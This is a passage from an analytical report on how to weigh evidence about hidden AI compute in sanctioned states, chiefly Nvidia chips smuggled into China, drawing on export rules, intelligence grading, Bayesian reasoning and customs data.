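# Evidence standards for claims about sanctioned states' hidden computing power

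## What counts as hidden compute, and what a claim about it asserts

Compute is the capacity to run AI calculations, and it depends mainly on the number and type of specialised chips someone has. The United States and some of its allies restrict the sale of the best chips to some countries, China above all. Hidden compute is any compute these countries have beyond what official figures show. Governments, journalists and research groups often claim that they have gained it by smuggling in foreign chips, taking over other people's hardware or converting equipment they already owned.

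*Diversion and resale* (2026), by Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI hardware, estimates that 660,000 H100-equivalents of compute had been smuggled into China by the end of 2025. The unit is based on a widely used Nvidia chip. The estimate comes from simulations run on cases from indictments and press investigations, and its 90% interval is 290,000 to 1.6 million. The central estimate would be about a third of all the compute in China.

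The 660,000 figure is right only if someone made the chips and sold them outside China, someone moved them in, and the move broke a rule in force at the time. The conversion of several chip models into one unit must also be sound. The "third" also depends on an estimate of China's total compute, which is hard to estimate too.

### Chips, servers and the reasons for restricting them

An AI chip, usually a graphics processing unit (GPU), performs a huge number of simple calculations at once. Training a model (building it from data) and inference (running it for users) consist mostly of such calculations. Nvidia, a US company, is the largest seller of AI chips. Claims about China often involve two generations of Nvidia chips: Hopper, which includes the H100, H200 and H800, and the newer Blackwell, which includes the B200, B300, GB200 and GB300.

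Buyers rarely run these chips singly. Manufacturers mount them in servers, often eight to a machine, and operators install these in data centres with cables and cooling equipment. Some servers are the size of a refrigerator and weigh several thousand pounds, according to GZERO Media, so large-scale smuggling tends to involve forklifts. Sources also report quantities in different units. One indictment gives a number of servers, another a sum in dollars, and a press investigation may count chips. Epoch AI's methodology for its chip sales data cites an estimate that a complete eight-chip H100 server costs about 38% more than the eight chips alone, so dividing a server bill by the price of a bare chip gives too many chips.

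The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the arm of the US Commerce Department that licenses exports, has restricted exports of advanced AI chips to China since October 2022. Its official reason is that such chips are "critical for military advantage", as it wrote in a notice revising its October 2023 rules.

These rules are export controls, which differ from sanctions. Export controls require a seller to get a licence to send a given item to a given country, buyer or use, while sanctions forbid dealings with a government, company or person, often whatever the goods. The two regimes overlap. Mondaq's *BIS Issues Sweeping Additional Restrictions On Semiconductors And Advanced Computing* explained that US export rules generally cover a foreign-made product once US content makes up 25% of it, but that the threshold is 10% for sanctioned jurisdictions. China is mostly subject to export controls,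 which complicates claims about it. A crate of servers bound for North Korea is suspect because of its destination alone, but one bound for Shanghai may be legal, depending on the chip, the date and the buyer.

### The accounting

A state's compute at a given moment is a sum:

compute available = lawful imports + domestic production + diverted hardware + seized or repurposed hardware + remote access − hardware retired

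Diversion means moving controlled hardware from a permitted buyer or country to a prohibited one; most of what people call chip smuggling is diversion. Seizure means that the sanctioned state takes over hardware that others own within its reach, such as a foreign firm's servers on its soil. Confiscation of outbound chips by customs officers in an enforcing country is interception, which adds nothing to the sanctioned state's computing power. Repurposing means converting hardware made for another use, such as gaming cards or mining machines, to AI or military work. Remote access means renting computing power located in another country, so no chip crosses the border. The volumes are large. In the Malaysian state of Johor, Chinese technology companies lease about 65% of data-centre capacity, according to an S&P Global report cited in The Korea Times' *The Nvidia scandal brings scrutiny of Chinese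 access to American chip technology*.

Epoch AI counted public allegations of smuggling covering nearly 300,000 H100-equivalents, which it put at a quarter of what China had imported legally or made itself. Legal imports and domestic production therefore come to roughly 1.2 million. Adding the estimated 660,000 smuggled gives a total of a little under 1.9 million and a smuggled share of about 35%. That share falls to a fifth at the lower bound of 290,000 and rises to 57% at the upper bound of 1.6 million.

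That total excludes rented compute because Epoch AI counted only hardware that physically entered China. ChinaTalk, a newsletter on Chinese technology and policy, estimated in November 2026 that remote access supplied about a fifth of China's compute. Its April estimate was more than a third, and the newer figure comes from a new model of the whole supply. Totals for "China's compute" can therefore differ widely just because some include rented compute and others don't.

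The terms also overlap. Huawei, China's leading designer of AI chips, relied in 2024 and 2025 on a stock of dies (the silicon at a chip's core) made by the Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC, according to SemiAnalysis, a chip research firm. Those processors could be classed as domestic production or foreign supply, but an estimate that includes them under both counts them twice. Estimates that start from Epoch AI's sales data, on the other hand, will miss repurposed gaming cards, because those data exclude gaming cards even though some AI developers use them.

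The sum describes a stock, the amount on hand at one date, while most evidence concerns flows, the amounts that arrived over a period. Epoch AI's central estimates of the flow are 159,000 H100-equivalents in 2024 and 480,000 in 2025. (They add up to slightly less than 660,000 because medians of lopsided distributions do not add.) Treating 660,000 as an annual rate overstates even the peak year by more than a third. Retirement reduces the stock. Epoch AI gives data-centre chips a likely life of three to six years, so little of what arrived in 2024 and 2025 will have worn out yet, but the A100s that Nvidia sold from 2020 are reaching that age. The estimate also stops at December 2025, so it doesn't cover the eleven months since.

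### One unit for unlike chips

The H100-equivalent, or H100e, is a unit for adding up the computing power of different chips. A chip's H100e value is its peak speed on dense 8-bit operations divided by the H100's.

In the largest case in Epoch AI's table, US prosecutors allege that employees of the server maker Super Micro diverted $2.5 billion worth of Nvidia servers. Epoch AI converts that sum into about 80,000 chips and assumes that half were B200s. Its table implies a value of about 2.5 H100e for each B200 and about 1 for each of the other chips. That gives 40,000 × 2.5 + 40,000 × 1 = 140,000 H100e, close to Epoch AI's own entry of 141,000.

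A claim that gives a chip count without naming the model is close to useless, because models differ so much in computing power. The H20, for example, was a slowed-down Hopper chip that Nvidia designed to comply with the US limits for China. Epoch AI counts almost $18 billion of H20 imports as around 220,000 H100e. At roughly $12,000 a chip, that is 1.5 million chips, or about 0.15 H100e each. "A million Nvidia chips" could mean 150,000 H100e or 2.5 million, depending on the model.

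H100e counts only peak speed, so it leaves out memory, the links between chips and the quality of the software. The H200 and the H100 have the same H100e value, but the H200 has 141 gigabytes of memory and the H100 has 80. In a test that had each chip serve a Qwen language model at a set speed per user, SemiAnalysis' *Qwen 3.8 Flash Next 176B-A6B · Chip comparison* recorded 16,508 tokens (word fragments) per second on the H200 and 4,983 on the H100, a ratio of 3.3. The test covered one model under one setup, and the ratio fell to 2.7 at a faster speed per user, but both figures are far above the ratio of 1 that equal H100e values imply. In November 2026, Epoch AI itself published an index for comparing inference hardware that adds memory and communication between chips to raw speed. H100e remains the common unit for smuggling estimates, probably because every specification sheet lists peak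 speed.

### What US law restricts as of December 2026

US rules measure chips by total processing performance (TPP), which multiplies peak speed by the number of bits in each operation. An H100 or H200 scores a little under 16,000. BIS's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (January 2026) set a TPP limit of 21,000 and a limit on memory bandwidth. BIS reviews exports to China and Macau case by case if the chip is below both limits, and the exporter has to meet conditions such as independent testing in the United States. If the chip exceeds either limit, BIS presumes that it will refuse. The Blackwell B200 scores about 2.5 times as high as an H100, or nearly twice the TPP limit.

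An export licence for an H200 does not show that the chip reached a Chinese data centre. The House Foreign Affairs Committee disclosed that the Commerce Department had approved 879,000 Nvidia and AMD chips for Chinese buyers between December 2025 and May 2026, but The Straits Times' *US signed off on sales of nearly 900,000 AI chips to China* noted that it was not immediately clear how many had shipped. The Chinese government also restricted purchases, as Nvidia acknowledged in an August filing cited in The Korea Times' *Jensen Huang has argued chip sales to China will help the US* (2026). Nvidia booked $2.4 billion from H200 sales to China in the three months to October, according to Business Today's *Trump admin cleared 272,000 AI chips for Chinese tech giants*, and then halted shipments. At about $25,000 per chip, that is under 100,000 chips. Counting every licensed chip as a lawful import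 would therefore give a total that is far too high.

The rule on rented compute is newer, filed by BIS on 16 November 2026 and in effect three days later. Its stated purpose is to stop companies from using data centres in third countries to get round the existing restrictions (BIS, 2026). A supplier now needs a licence to send advanced chips to any data centre abroad that it knows will provide more than 12 million TPP to companies with headquarters or a parent in a restricted country. ChinaTalk equates that threshold to about 760 H100s. Data centres already above it have 90 days to obtain a licence (Morrison Foerster, *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access*, 2026). Compute that serves only "commercial recommender systems", the software that ranks products or videos for users, is exempt.

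BIS also now maintains that an older control always covered chips abroad if a Chinese company bought them, directly or indirectly, or remotely used more than half the computing power, according to Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026). But WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) quotes earlier BIS advice that providing computational capacity as a service fell outside the agency's regulations. Morrison Foerster calls the new assertions contestable. In April, Epoch AI had described such renting as generally permitted. Depending on the reading, remote access to the same rack in Johor could be lawful or a violation going back several years.

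Russia, Iran and North Korea face tighter limits than China. All four countries are in Country Group D:5, the US list of arms-embargoed destinations, but the January easing applies only to China and Macau. BIS presumes that it will refuse a licence to export even an H200 to the other three, and the rental rule covers their companies too. An exporter who wants to sell H200s to a Chinese data centre must also list any remote users from Russia, Iran or North Korea. These three countries are also under broad US sanctions. Their lawful imports of current AI chips should therefore be close to zero, and a recent Nvidia data-centre chip found in one of them would be nearly conclusive evidence of an illegal import. The harder task is to show that such chips are there, and how many.

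### Five links

A complete claim about hidden compute has five parts: the chips exist, they are in the country, the named operator runs them, the operator uses them as stated, and they got there unlawfully. Many claims contain fewer. Epoch AI's figure of 660,000, for example, isn't tied to a particular operator or use. A claim that a named laboratory trained a named model on smuggled chips in its own data centre contains all five, and it is easy to underestimate how much the extra detail lowers the chance that the whole claim is true. If each part had an 80% chance of being true given the ones before it, a claim with three parts would be true about half the time and a claim with five about a third of the time.

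Proof of one step in a claim about hidden compute is regularly taken for proof of the next. Megaspeed, a Singapore-based cloud company, imported at least 136,000 Nvidia GPUs, and Nvidia catalogued the equivalent of about 86,000 at its sites. The chips exist, and about 50,000 are unaccounted for, but this does not show that they are in China. Epoch AI's simulation allows for anywhere from none to all of them being there. Megaspeed denies wrongdoing. On 1 December 2026 Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, told members of Congress in a prepared statement that to the best of his knowledge Megaspeed had not diverted chips to China. By the end of the day, according to the Democratic congressman Gregory Meeks, Huang had agreed under oath that some Nvidia chips had been diverted there. *'Troubling and potentially telling'* (Gioino, 2026) treats this as a shift in Huang's position. It is one, but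 the two statements are compatible, because the first was about Megaspeed and the second was about Nvidia chips in general. "Some" is also consistent with a total of either 6,000 or 660,000 chips.

Evidence that chips are in China doesn't establish who operates them. Selling export-controlled chips is legal inside China, so dealers advertise them, and a photograph of a server in a dealer's shop may be good evidence that the hardware arrived without showing who runs it now. Knowing the operator doesn't establish how the chips are used, either. The Straits Times' *Nvidia lawyer says Chinese tech giants gave US government feedback* recounts a Reuters report that a university closely linked to China's military acquired H200s in October 2026 although it was on a US export blacklist. If the report is right, the buyer is known and the sale was probably unlawful because of who the buyer was, but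 the university might be using the chips for weapons research or for coursework.

Evidence can also bear on whether chips were used without establishing where they were. Will DePue, formerly of OpenAI, found signs of Blackwell chips in six leading models from four Chinese laboratories, according to ChinaTalk, but the laboratories could have rented the chips abroad or smuggled them into China.

Legality depends heavily on the chip model. Nvidia could lawfully sell the H800 to China until October 2023 and the H20 from February 2024 to April 2025, so a Hopper chip in a Chinese server rack proves little by itself. The US has never allowed general sales of Blackwell chips to China, so a Blackwell chip physically located there is strong evidence of diversion, even if nobody can say who brought it in.

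## How intelligence agencies, courts and sanctions monitors grade evidence

Intelligence agencies, courts and sanctions monitors have written rules for deciding how far to trust incomplete evidence. People who argue about hidden compute borrow terms from these rules, often loosely. An official who has "high confidence" that a firm diverted chips is making a much weaker claim than a prosecutor who has proved it in court.

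### Rating the source and the report separately

British naval intelligence devised the Admiralty scale in 1939, and NATO later adopted it. An analyst gives each report a letter for the reliability of its source, from A (completely reliable) to E (unreliable), and a number for the credibility of the information, from 1 (confirmed by other sources) to 5 (improbable). F and 6 mean the analyst can't judge. A report marked B2 comes from a source with a strong record and fits other reporting, but nobody has confirmed it independently (pangearesearch, *The Admiralty Code / NATO 6x6 System*).

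Analysts must consider the two ratings, one for the source's reliability and one for the information's credibility, "independently of each other", according to the rules reproduced on the site of ETURWG, a working group on how information systems should represent uncertainty. Even a careful source can pass on a false rumour. Suppose a Shenzhen chip dealer known for exaggerating gives a reporter a list of serial numbers, and Nvidia's records match them to servers sold in Malaysia. An analyst would still rate the dealer D or E for reliability, but would rate the serial numbers 1 for credibility.

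Under the same rules, the number is 5 if a report contradicts earlier reporting or clashes sharply with the target's known behaviour, and 6 if there is nothing to compare it with. The first accurate report of a new smuggling route will therefore tend to get a 5 or 6, while a false story that fits what analysts already believe can get a 2. There is also no rule for converting a rating such as C3 into a probability.

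### Likelihood and confidence

US intelligence agencies do use probabilities. Their rules are in Intelligence Community Directive 203, ODNI's *Analytic Standards* (2015). (ODNI is the Office of the Director of National Intelligence, which oversees the agencies.) The directive ties seven terms to seven ranges:

| Term | Probability |
|---|---|
| Almost no chance | 1–5% |
| Very unlikely | 5–20% |
| Unlikely | 20–45% |
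| Roughly even chance | 45–55% |
| Likely | 55–80% |
| Very likely | 80–95% |
| Almost certain | 95–99% |

"May" and "could" are not on the list. A headline that China "may" hold a million smuggled chips gives no probability at all.

Likelihood is how probable an event is, and confidence is how good the basis for that judgment is, including the quantity and quality of the sources. ODNI forbids analysts to put a confidence level and a likelihood in the same sentence, because readers confuse them. For example, Epoch AI's 90% interval for smuggled compute implies a chance of about 95% that smugglers had brought more than 290,000 H100e into China by the end of 2025, which is on the border between "very likely" and "almost certain". But that figure holds only if the simulation's assumptions are right. Confidence in the estimate depends on how far those assumptions can be trusted, which the width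 of the interval doesn't measure.

Probability and confidence are not completely separable. The National Intelligence University, which teaches US intelligence staff, gave two invented examples in a 2019 paper that ODNI released in 2024. An analyst can sensibly write that Sylvania will probably invade Freedonia and that confidence in this is moderate. But it makes no sense to write that Sylvania will almost certainly invade, with low confidence, because a probability near 100% needs a solid basis.

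The same paper strongly criticizes how agencies use confidence levels, which the directive never defined. Every agency put the quality of the sources first, but some also weighed the number of assumptions, the difficulty of the question or the chance of deception, so "moderate confidence" may mean different things at different agencies. The US agencies' October 2002 estimate of Iraq's weapons of mass destruction, which was badly wrong, also used confidence levels without explaining them. Congress responded in 2004 by requiring reviews of how analysts express uncertainty.

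A practitioner writing in The Cipher Brief called the scale of probability terms "restrictive and cumbersome" and thought analysts "quite unlikely" to use it, meaning less than 30% of the time. That cutoff matches no band on the scale, which gives the complaint some support but also shows why someone would want fixed bands.

ODNI's rule on assumptions may be more useful for compute claims than either scale. Analysts have to separate what they know from what they assume, explain how the conclusion would change if an assumption is wrong, and identify evidence that would change their minds. In the Super Micro case, for example, prosecutors allege the $2.5 billion figure, and Epoch AI assumes that half the chips were B200s. An invoice listing the chip models would change the estimate.

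### Evidence that separates one explanation from another

In the CIA's *Psychology of Intelligence Analysis* (1999), a collection of his articles for the agency, Richards Heuer worried that analysts pick a favourite explanation early and then collect support for it. He describes his remedy in the chapter *Analysis of Competing Hypotheses*. Analysts first list every plausible explanation, preferably in a group with different perspectives, because people are bad at thinking of all the possibilities. They then list the evidence and arguments for and against each one. Finally, they make a matrix with the hypotheses across the top and the evidence down the side, and judge how well each item separates the hypotheses, which Heuer calls its "diagnosticity". A fever, for example, is good evidence that a patient is ill but does little to identify the illness.

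Analysts then favour the explanation with the least evidence against it, which is often not the one with the most evidence for it. Agencies adopted techniques like this partly to counter confirmation bias (Dhami, 2019). *Applying Epistemology to Analysis* (Niemoczynski, 2025) describes Heuer's work as still widely influential.

The roughly 50,000 Megaspeed GPUs that Nvidia has not catalogued could be in China, in data centres elsewhere that Nvidia has not visited, or with lawful buyers whose purchases are missing from the records. The gap between imports and inventory fits all three explanations, so even a large gap doesn't favour one over the others. The China explanation would be weaker if an undisclosed site in Indonesia had an electricity contract big enough to run 50,000 GPUs, and stronger if serial numbers from the missing batch turned up in a Shenzhen repair shop.

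Heuer's matrix shows which evidence matters but not how much. Bayes' rule, a theorem of probability, supplies the amount. It is easiest to use with odds, the probability that a claim is true divided by the probability that it is false:

new odds = old odds × likelihood ratio

likelihood ratio = probability of the evidence if the claim is true ÷ probability of the evidence if the claim is false

Suppose an analyst thinks there is a 10% chance, or odds of 1 to 9, that a cloud company in Southeast Asia is diverting servers to China. The company then refuses to let inspectors count its servers. The analyst guesses that 60% of diverting companies would refuse, and 20% of honest ones, since some honest companies protect their customers' privacy. The likelihood ratio is 60 ÷ 20 = 3, so the new odds are 3 to 9, or 1 to 3. The refusal raises the probability of diversion from 10% to 25%, which means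 the company is still probably innocent.

If the company had allowed access instead, the same guesses would give a ratio of 40 ÷ 80 = 0.5. The odds would fall to 1 to 18, a probability of about 5%.

Now suppose the analyst learns that the company is only two years old and has grown very fast. The AI boom has produced many young, fast-growing cloud companies, so perhaps 90% of diverting companies fit this description and 85% of honest ones do too. The ratio is 1.06, which raises the probability from 10% to 10.5%. Evidence that is about equally likely either way barely changes the probability, even if it takes up most of the report. Much writing on chip smuggling consists of this kind of evidence, such as a shell company in Singapore, a director with a Chinese passport or an address in a shared office, all of which are also common among lawful traders in the region.

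Nobody has measured how often diverting companies refuse inspections, so the 60% and 20% are guesses, and they can make the result look more precise than it is. The method is still useful because the analyst has to consider how probable the evidence would be if the claim were false. It also shows why people who agree about the evidence can disagree about the conclusion. With a ratio of 3, someone who initially thinks the claim is 50% likely ends at 75%, while someone who starts at 1% ends at about 3%. Analysts can multiply the ratios from several reports only if the reports are independent.

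### Open-source investigators and UN panels

Much of the public evidence on chips consists of online posts, photographs and company records. The UN human rights office (OHCHR) set out how to handle such material in the *Berkeley Protocol on Digital Open Source Investigations* (final version 2022), which it wrote for people investigating war crimes and human rights abuses.

If a photograph of a Blackwell server appears on a Chinese dealer's social media account, an investigator following the protocol looks for the earliest copy, checks whether the account's other posts suggest that its owner is really in China, and asks who pays the owner. The investigator also looks for signs of editing and examines the metadata, the hidden record of when and on what device someone took the picture, though platforms often remove this on upload. The next step is to check details that anyone can verify, such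 as the building in the background or the length of the shadows. Because posts disappear, the investigator should save at least the web address, the page's source code and a dated image of the full page, and preferably a hash value, a digital fingerprint that shows whether the file has changed since.

OHCHR also distinguishes internal consistency, which means an account doesn't contradict itself, from corroboration, which requires outside information that fits the account. A dealer's price list, photographs and delivery times may agree with each other because the dealer made them all up.

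UN sanctions panels face a similar problem and have fewer photographs. The Security Council appointed them to investigate breaches of its sanctions on Iran, North Korea and other states, but they couldn't compel anyone to testify. Their evidentiary standard comes from a 2006 report by one of the Council's working groups. Under it, experts should rely on verified documents and on what they have seen themselves. When they can't inspect something, they should corroborate the information through several independent sources and reach the highest standard achievable. The Council never made this standard binding. Its *Resolution 1732 (2006)* only "takes note with interest" of the report. According to the *Compendium* of the High Level Review of United Nations Sanctions, some members of expert groups later called for clearer published methods, partly so that governments would share information more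 willingly.

The UN Panel of Experts on Iran applied this standard in its *Final report of the Panel of Experts established pursuant to resolution 1929* (2014). The panel investigated 30 cases of goods with both civilian and military uses. Governments had stopped the goods because of intelligence about where they were going, and most fell below the thresholds for control, so the hardware itself proved little. Several governments also told the panel that they had detected fewer Iranian purchasing attempts since mid-2013. The panel thought this might reflect a better political climate, but wrote that it could not confirm the decline independently because reports reached it late. Similarly, a recent drop in the number of known chip-smuggling cases may just mean that newer cases haven't come to light yet.

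The North Korea panel's last report contained a strong circumstantial case. 38 North's *UN Panel of Experts* (2024) describes the evidence about the Angara, a ship that governments had identified as an ammunition carrier. In September 2023, the ship delivered 300 containers from the North Korean port of Rajin to a Russian naval facility. Other information suggested that the cargo was explosive and went on by rail to a military supply site near the front in Ukraine. 38 North acknowledges that there was no "irrefutable direct evidence". But munitions would explain each of these facts much better than ordinary freight would, so the likelihood ratio can be high even without an inspection of the cargo.

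Russia ended the UN panel of experts on North Korea sanctions by vetoing its renewal on 28 March 2024, and the mandate ran out on 30 April, according to Security Council Report's *May 2024 Monthly Forecast* (2024). The panel had included Chinese and Russian experts, according to the United States Studies Centre's *The new face of North Korean sanctions monitoring*. Its replacement, the Multilateral Sanctions Monitoring Team, consists of the United States and ten of its partners, and its first report is based on information from those governments. The team's findings may be just as accurate, but they carry less weight with a sceptic because no member had a reason to object. No UN panel has ever monitored chips in China, because the controls on them are American and allied measures rather than UN sanctions.

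### From "reason to know" to proof beyond reasonable doubt

US export rules start from what the seller knew. The Export Administration Regulations define "knowledge" to include "reason to know", which covers awareness of a high probability that something is true. Officials can infer that awareness when a seller deliberately avoids the facts. If a months-old company with no data centre orders $200 million worth of servers and the seller asks no questions, the seller may legally "know" that the servers are going somewhere else. The definition also matters for the November 2026 rule on rented compute, which depends on what a supplier knows about the data centre's customers.

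"Reason to know" describes the seller's state of mind. How well anyone has to prove a violation is a different question, and the answer depends on what is at stake:

| Standard | Where it applies | What it takes |
|---|---|---|
| Reasonable cause to believe | Adding a company to the Entity List, a US export blacklist | Specific facts suggesting that the company threatens US security or foreign policy interests |
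| Probable cause | A US indictment | A fair probability that the accused committed the crime |
| Reasonable grounds to believe | Most UN commissions of inquiry | A reasonable basis in the evidence, well short of criminal proof |
| Preponderance of the evidence | A contested BIS civil penalty | More likely than not |
| Beyond reasonable doubt | A criminal conviction | No reasonable alternative explanation left |

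In the protocol, OHCHR notes the gap between the evidence standards of UN commissions and those of criminal courts. Sanctions bodies have at times listed people on less evidence than any court would require. Security Council Report's *January 2007 Monthly Forecast* (2007) judged that new UN rules for listing people were a marked improvement but still fell short of judicial standards, and that the people concerned had no chance to respond.

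The same facts can therefore lead to different and equally proper decisions. For example, a licensing officer, a prosecutor and a forecaster could each act differently after reading the same file on a Malaysian server buyer and agreeing that there is a 40% chance it diverts chips to China.

The licensing officer can refuse the next shipment. If wrongly approving it would do four times as much harm as wrongly refusing it, refusing is better whenever the chance of diversion exceeds 1 in 5. The prosecutor should not ask a jury to convict. US courts generally avoid putting a number on reasonable doubt, but the old legal maxim that it is better for ten guilty people to go free than for one innocent person to suffer, taken literally, requires a probability of guilt above 10 in 11, or 91%. A prosecutor also has to show that a particular person broke the rules wilfully, and may have to do it without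 intelligence that the government wants to keep secret.

The forecaster has no threshold to meet. Suppose the buyer received 10,000 chips and diverted either all of them or none. If the forecaster thinks there is a 40% chance that the buyer diverted them, the forecaster adds 4,000 to the expected total, even though the true figure is either 0 or 10,000.

A verdict on one question can mislead when people apply it to another. A refused licence doesn't show that the buyer smuggled anything, and a buyer with no conviction may still have smuggled. An estimate that counted only convictions would be far too low, and one that counted every blacklisted company as a smuggler could be far too high.

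### Sources with something to gain

Most people who know anything about chip smuggling have a stake in how much of it there seems to be. ODNI tells analysts to describe a source's motivation and possible bias, and OHCHR tells investigators to look at funding, affiliations and agendas, but neither tells them to reject a source on those grounds.

Bayes' rule shows why a report from a source with an interest in the claim can be worth much less and still count in its favour. Suppose a source with no stake would report diversion 60% of the time if it were happening and 6% of the time if it weren't. The report is 10 times as likely if the claim is true, so it would raise a 10% probability to about 53%. A source who wants tighter controls is quicker to see diversion, and might report it 90% of the time if it were happening and 45% if it weren't. That report is only twice as likely if the claim is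 true, so it would raise 10% to about 18%. A report has no value only if the source was equally likely to make it whether or not the claim was true. It makes the claim less probable only if the source was more likely to make it when the claim was false, which would be strange.

It is not always obvious whether a source benefits from a high or a low smuggling estimate. Legislators who want tighter controls benefit from large totals, but the officials who enforce the existing controls may not, because a large total makes them look as if they have failed. Chip sellers such as Nvidia would like smuggling to look rare, since it invites new restrictions, but they can also use a large total to argue that controls don't work. An analyst has to look at what a source was arguing for at the time.

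Statements against the speaker's own interest deserve extra weight. Nvidia's chief executive had little reason to admit under oath that some chips had been diverted unless he believed it. His hedged denial about Megaspeed deserves less weight because it suited his company.

Accused parties deny almost every allegation. If 98% of guilty companies and nearly all innocent ones would issue a denial, its likelihood ratio is very close to 1, so it is almost no evidence either way. The same applies to the Chinese government's general denials of smuggling. A denial becomes evidence when it can be checked, for example when it gives the address of a data centre and invites others to count the servers.

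Short sellers, who profit when a company's share price falls, and security vendors, who sell protection against the threats they describe, are harder to grade. Both gain from alarm, but both may also have spent more money looking than any newspaper could, and a short seller who publishes falsehoods risks a lawsuit. The best approach is to judge their evidence separately from their claims. A genuine shipping record is as good from a short seller as from a customs officer, and a reader who can check it doesn't need to trust whoever published it. However, the publisher may have been selective. If a short seller publishes 40 genuine records of servers going to Hong Kong, the records establish 40 shipments, but readers still don't know how many records of ordinary deliveries were left out.

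## Trade and customs data

Customs agencies record nearly every lawful shipment that crosses a border, so investigators often look for smuggled chips in trade data first. Governments publish totals by product and partner country. Commercial vendors also sell individual customs declarations from some countries, including India, Vietnam and Russia, with the names of the buyer and seller. The totals cover far more trade, but investigators need the declarations to trace a particular shipment.

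### Product codes

Exporters and importers declare each shipment under a code from the Harmonized System, a product list that nearly all countries share up to the sixth digit. AI hardware can travel under several codes:

| Code | Official category | AI hardware that may fall under it |
|---|---|---|
| 854231 | Processors and controllers | Bare chips |
| 847150 | Processing units of computers | Complete servers |
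| 847330 | Parts and accessories of computers | Circuit boards carrying GPUs |

These customs codes don't separate AI chips from ordinary ones. *AI Infrastructure Trade Flows*, from the trade-data site OEC, shows that Hong Kong imported $61.2 billion of goods under 854231 in 2023, a fifth of the world total and more than mainland China imported. That sum includes processors for phones, cars and washing machines. The codes are also unrelated to the US classification that decides whether a chip needs an export licence, so a customs total can't show how much of the trade was restricted.

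### Comparing two countries' records

Mirror statistics compare one country's recorded exports with its partner's recorded imports of the same goods. Suppose Northland, which makes servers, records $500 million of server exports to Eastland in a year, while Eastland records only $320 million of server imports from Northland. Several innocent causes can produce a gap like this, so the $180 million difference alone does not show that servers disappeared on the way.

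Exporters usually value goods at the port of departure, while importers usually add freight and insurance, so Eastland's figure should actually be the higher of the two. Servers that leave in December may arrive in January, and so fall into the next year's imports. Some goods pass through a free-trade zone in Eastland and go on to another country without entering its import statistics. And some importers declare servers as computer parts. With invented but realistic numbers, the calculation goes like this:

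| Item | $ million |
|---|---|
| Northland's recorded exports | 500 |
| Freight and insurance at 2% | +10 |
| Net effect of shipments that cross the new year | −30 |
| Re-exports through the free-trade zone | −80 |
| Servers declared as parts | −35 |
| Imports Eastland should have recorded | 365 |
| Imports Eastland did record | 320 |
| Unexplained | 45 |

The unexplained $45 million is a quarter of the original gap. It would buy 150 servers at $300,000 each, or 1,200 chips if each server holds eight. The amount depends heavily on the corrections. If freight and insurance added 5% instead of 2%, it would be $60 million, a third more.

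The $80 million of re-exports explains part of the gap between Northland's and Eastland's figures, but those servers may have gone to a sanctioned state. Diversion can also leave no gap at all. If a company in Eastland imports a server, declares it correctly and then ships it out in a crate marked as furniture, the two countries' figures will still match.

### Sudden rises and unit values

A second method is to look for countries whose imports jump. Taiwan, where most Nvidia chips are made, exported $1.87 billion of computer systems to Malaysia in March 2025, up from $402 million in March 2024 and $3.4 million in March 2023, according to Tom's Hardware. TrendForce (2025), a market research firm, gave $2.40 billion for March 2025 and $161 million for March 2024. Both cite Taiwan's trade agency, but they probably grouped the product codes differently. Exports grew 366% in a year by the Tom's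 Hardware figures and about 1,390% by TrendForce's, so figures from the two series shouldn't be mixed.

Either way, the rise was huge and had at least three possible causes. Malaysia was building data centres quickly, many of them for Chinese tenants renting computing power. Buyers also had reason to hurry, because a US regulation called the AI Diffusion Rule was due to require licences for Nvidia's best chips almost everywhere from May 2025, though the US announced that month that it would rescind the rule. Finally, the chips may have been passing through Malaysia to China. All three would produce the same jump, so the jump alone has a likelihood ratio not far above 1 for diversion to China. Malaysian export records for the following months, or a count of servers in the new data centres, would better distinguish between the three. Fortune (2025) reported that the US had asked Malaysia to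 monitor every Nvidia shipment, and Malaysia's trade minister formed a task force to tighten the rules.

A shipment's unit value, its total value divided by the number of items in it, can reveal differences between goods that share a broad product code. Suppose an ordinary server costs $10,000 and an AI server with eight GPUs costs $260,000. If the average value of a country's imported servers rises from $10,000 to $60,000, about one in five is now an AI server, because 0.8 × 10,000 + 0.2 × 260,000 = 60,000. The method fails if the declared values are false, and smugglers have good reason to falsify them.

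### Nvidia's Singapore revenue

In one quarter of 2023, 15% of Nvidia's revenue came from Singapore. That was about $600 per resident, compared with $60 in the United States and $3 in China, Data Center Dynamics reported. In the quarter that ended in July 2025, the share was 22%, or $10.2 billion. Singapore has far too few data centres to use that much hardware, and the figures added to suspicion that it was a major smuggling hub.

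Nvidia reported its Singapore revenue by billing location. Many international companies centralise their invoices in Singapore and have the goods delivered elsewhere. In the year to January 2025, Nvidia billed $23.7 billion to Singapore, 18% of its revenue, while shipments there came to less than 2%. TrendForce's *Singapore States Less Than 1% of NVIDIA's Revenue Tied to Physical Shipments* (2025) quotes the Singaporean minister Tan See Leng as putting physical deliveries below 1% of the company's revenue.

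Treating the $23.7 billion as hardware delivered to Singapore would overstate deliveries at least ninefold. The excess of about $21 billion would buy some 840,000 chips at $25,000 each, more than Epoch AI's central estimate of all chips smuggled into China through 2025.

In its report for the quarter to July 2025, Nvidia said that over 99% of the export-controlled data-centre computing revenue billed to Singapore was for orders from customers based in the United States. This is good evidence against the theory that Singaporean shell companies buy directly from Nvidia for China. Nvidia has an interest in making this claim, but it did so in a securities filing, where a false statement could bring legal trouble. However, the figure covers only the first sale, and in the Super Micro case the alleged diversion came after Nvidia had sold the chips to a US-based customer.

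Later in 2025 Nvidia began reporting revenue by the location of customers' headquarters, and Singapore disappeared from the table. The pseudonymous analyst kakashiii111 (2025), in *Random Memories from When Nvidia and Singapore Were in a Relationship*, mocked the change as "a truly innovative accounting trick". The complaint is partly fair, since outsiders lost a series they had followed for years. However, Nvidia's *Segment Information* also restated the year to January 2025 on the new basis, which raised the reported figure for China (including Hong Kong) from $17.1 billion to $25.0 billion. Nvidia is therefore unlikely to have chosen the new method to hide Chinese demand.

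The restated table also helps explain the old Singapore figure. Customers headquartered outside the United States, Taiwan and China accounted for only $4.4 billion, so at least $19 billion of what Nvidia billed to Singapore must have come from companies headquartered in those three places.

The extra $8 billion for China doesn't measure smuggling either, because neither way of reporting shows where the chips are. Sales of gaming chips to a Chinese computer maker now count under China, even if it puts them in laptops that it sells in Europe. Similarly, Nvidia estimates that 76% of its data-centre revenue from Taiwanese customers in the year to January 2026 was for end customers in the United States and Europe.

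### Individual shipment records

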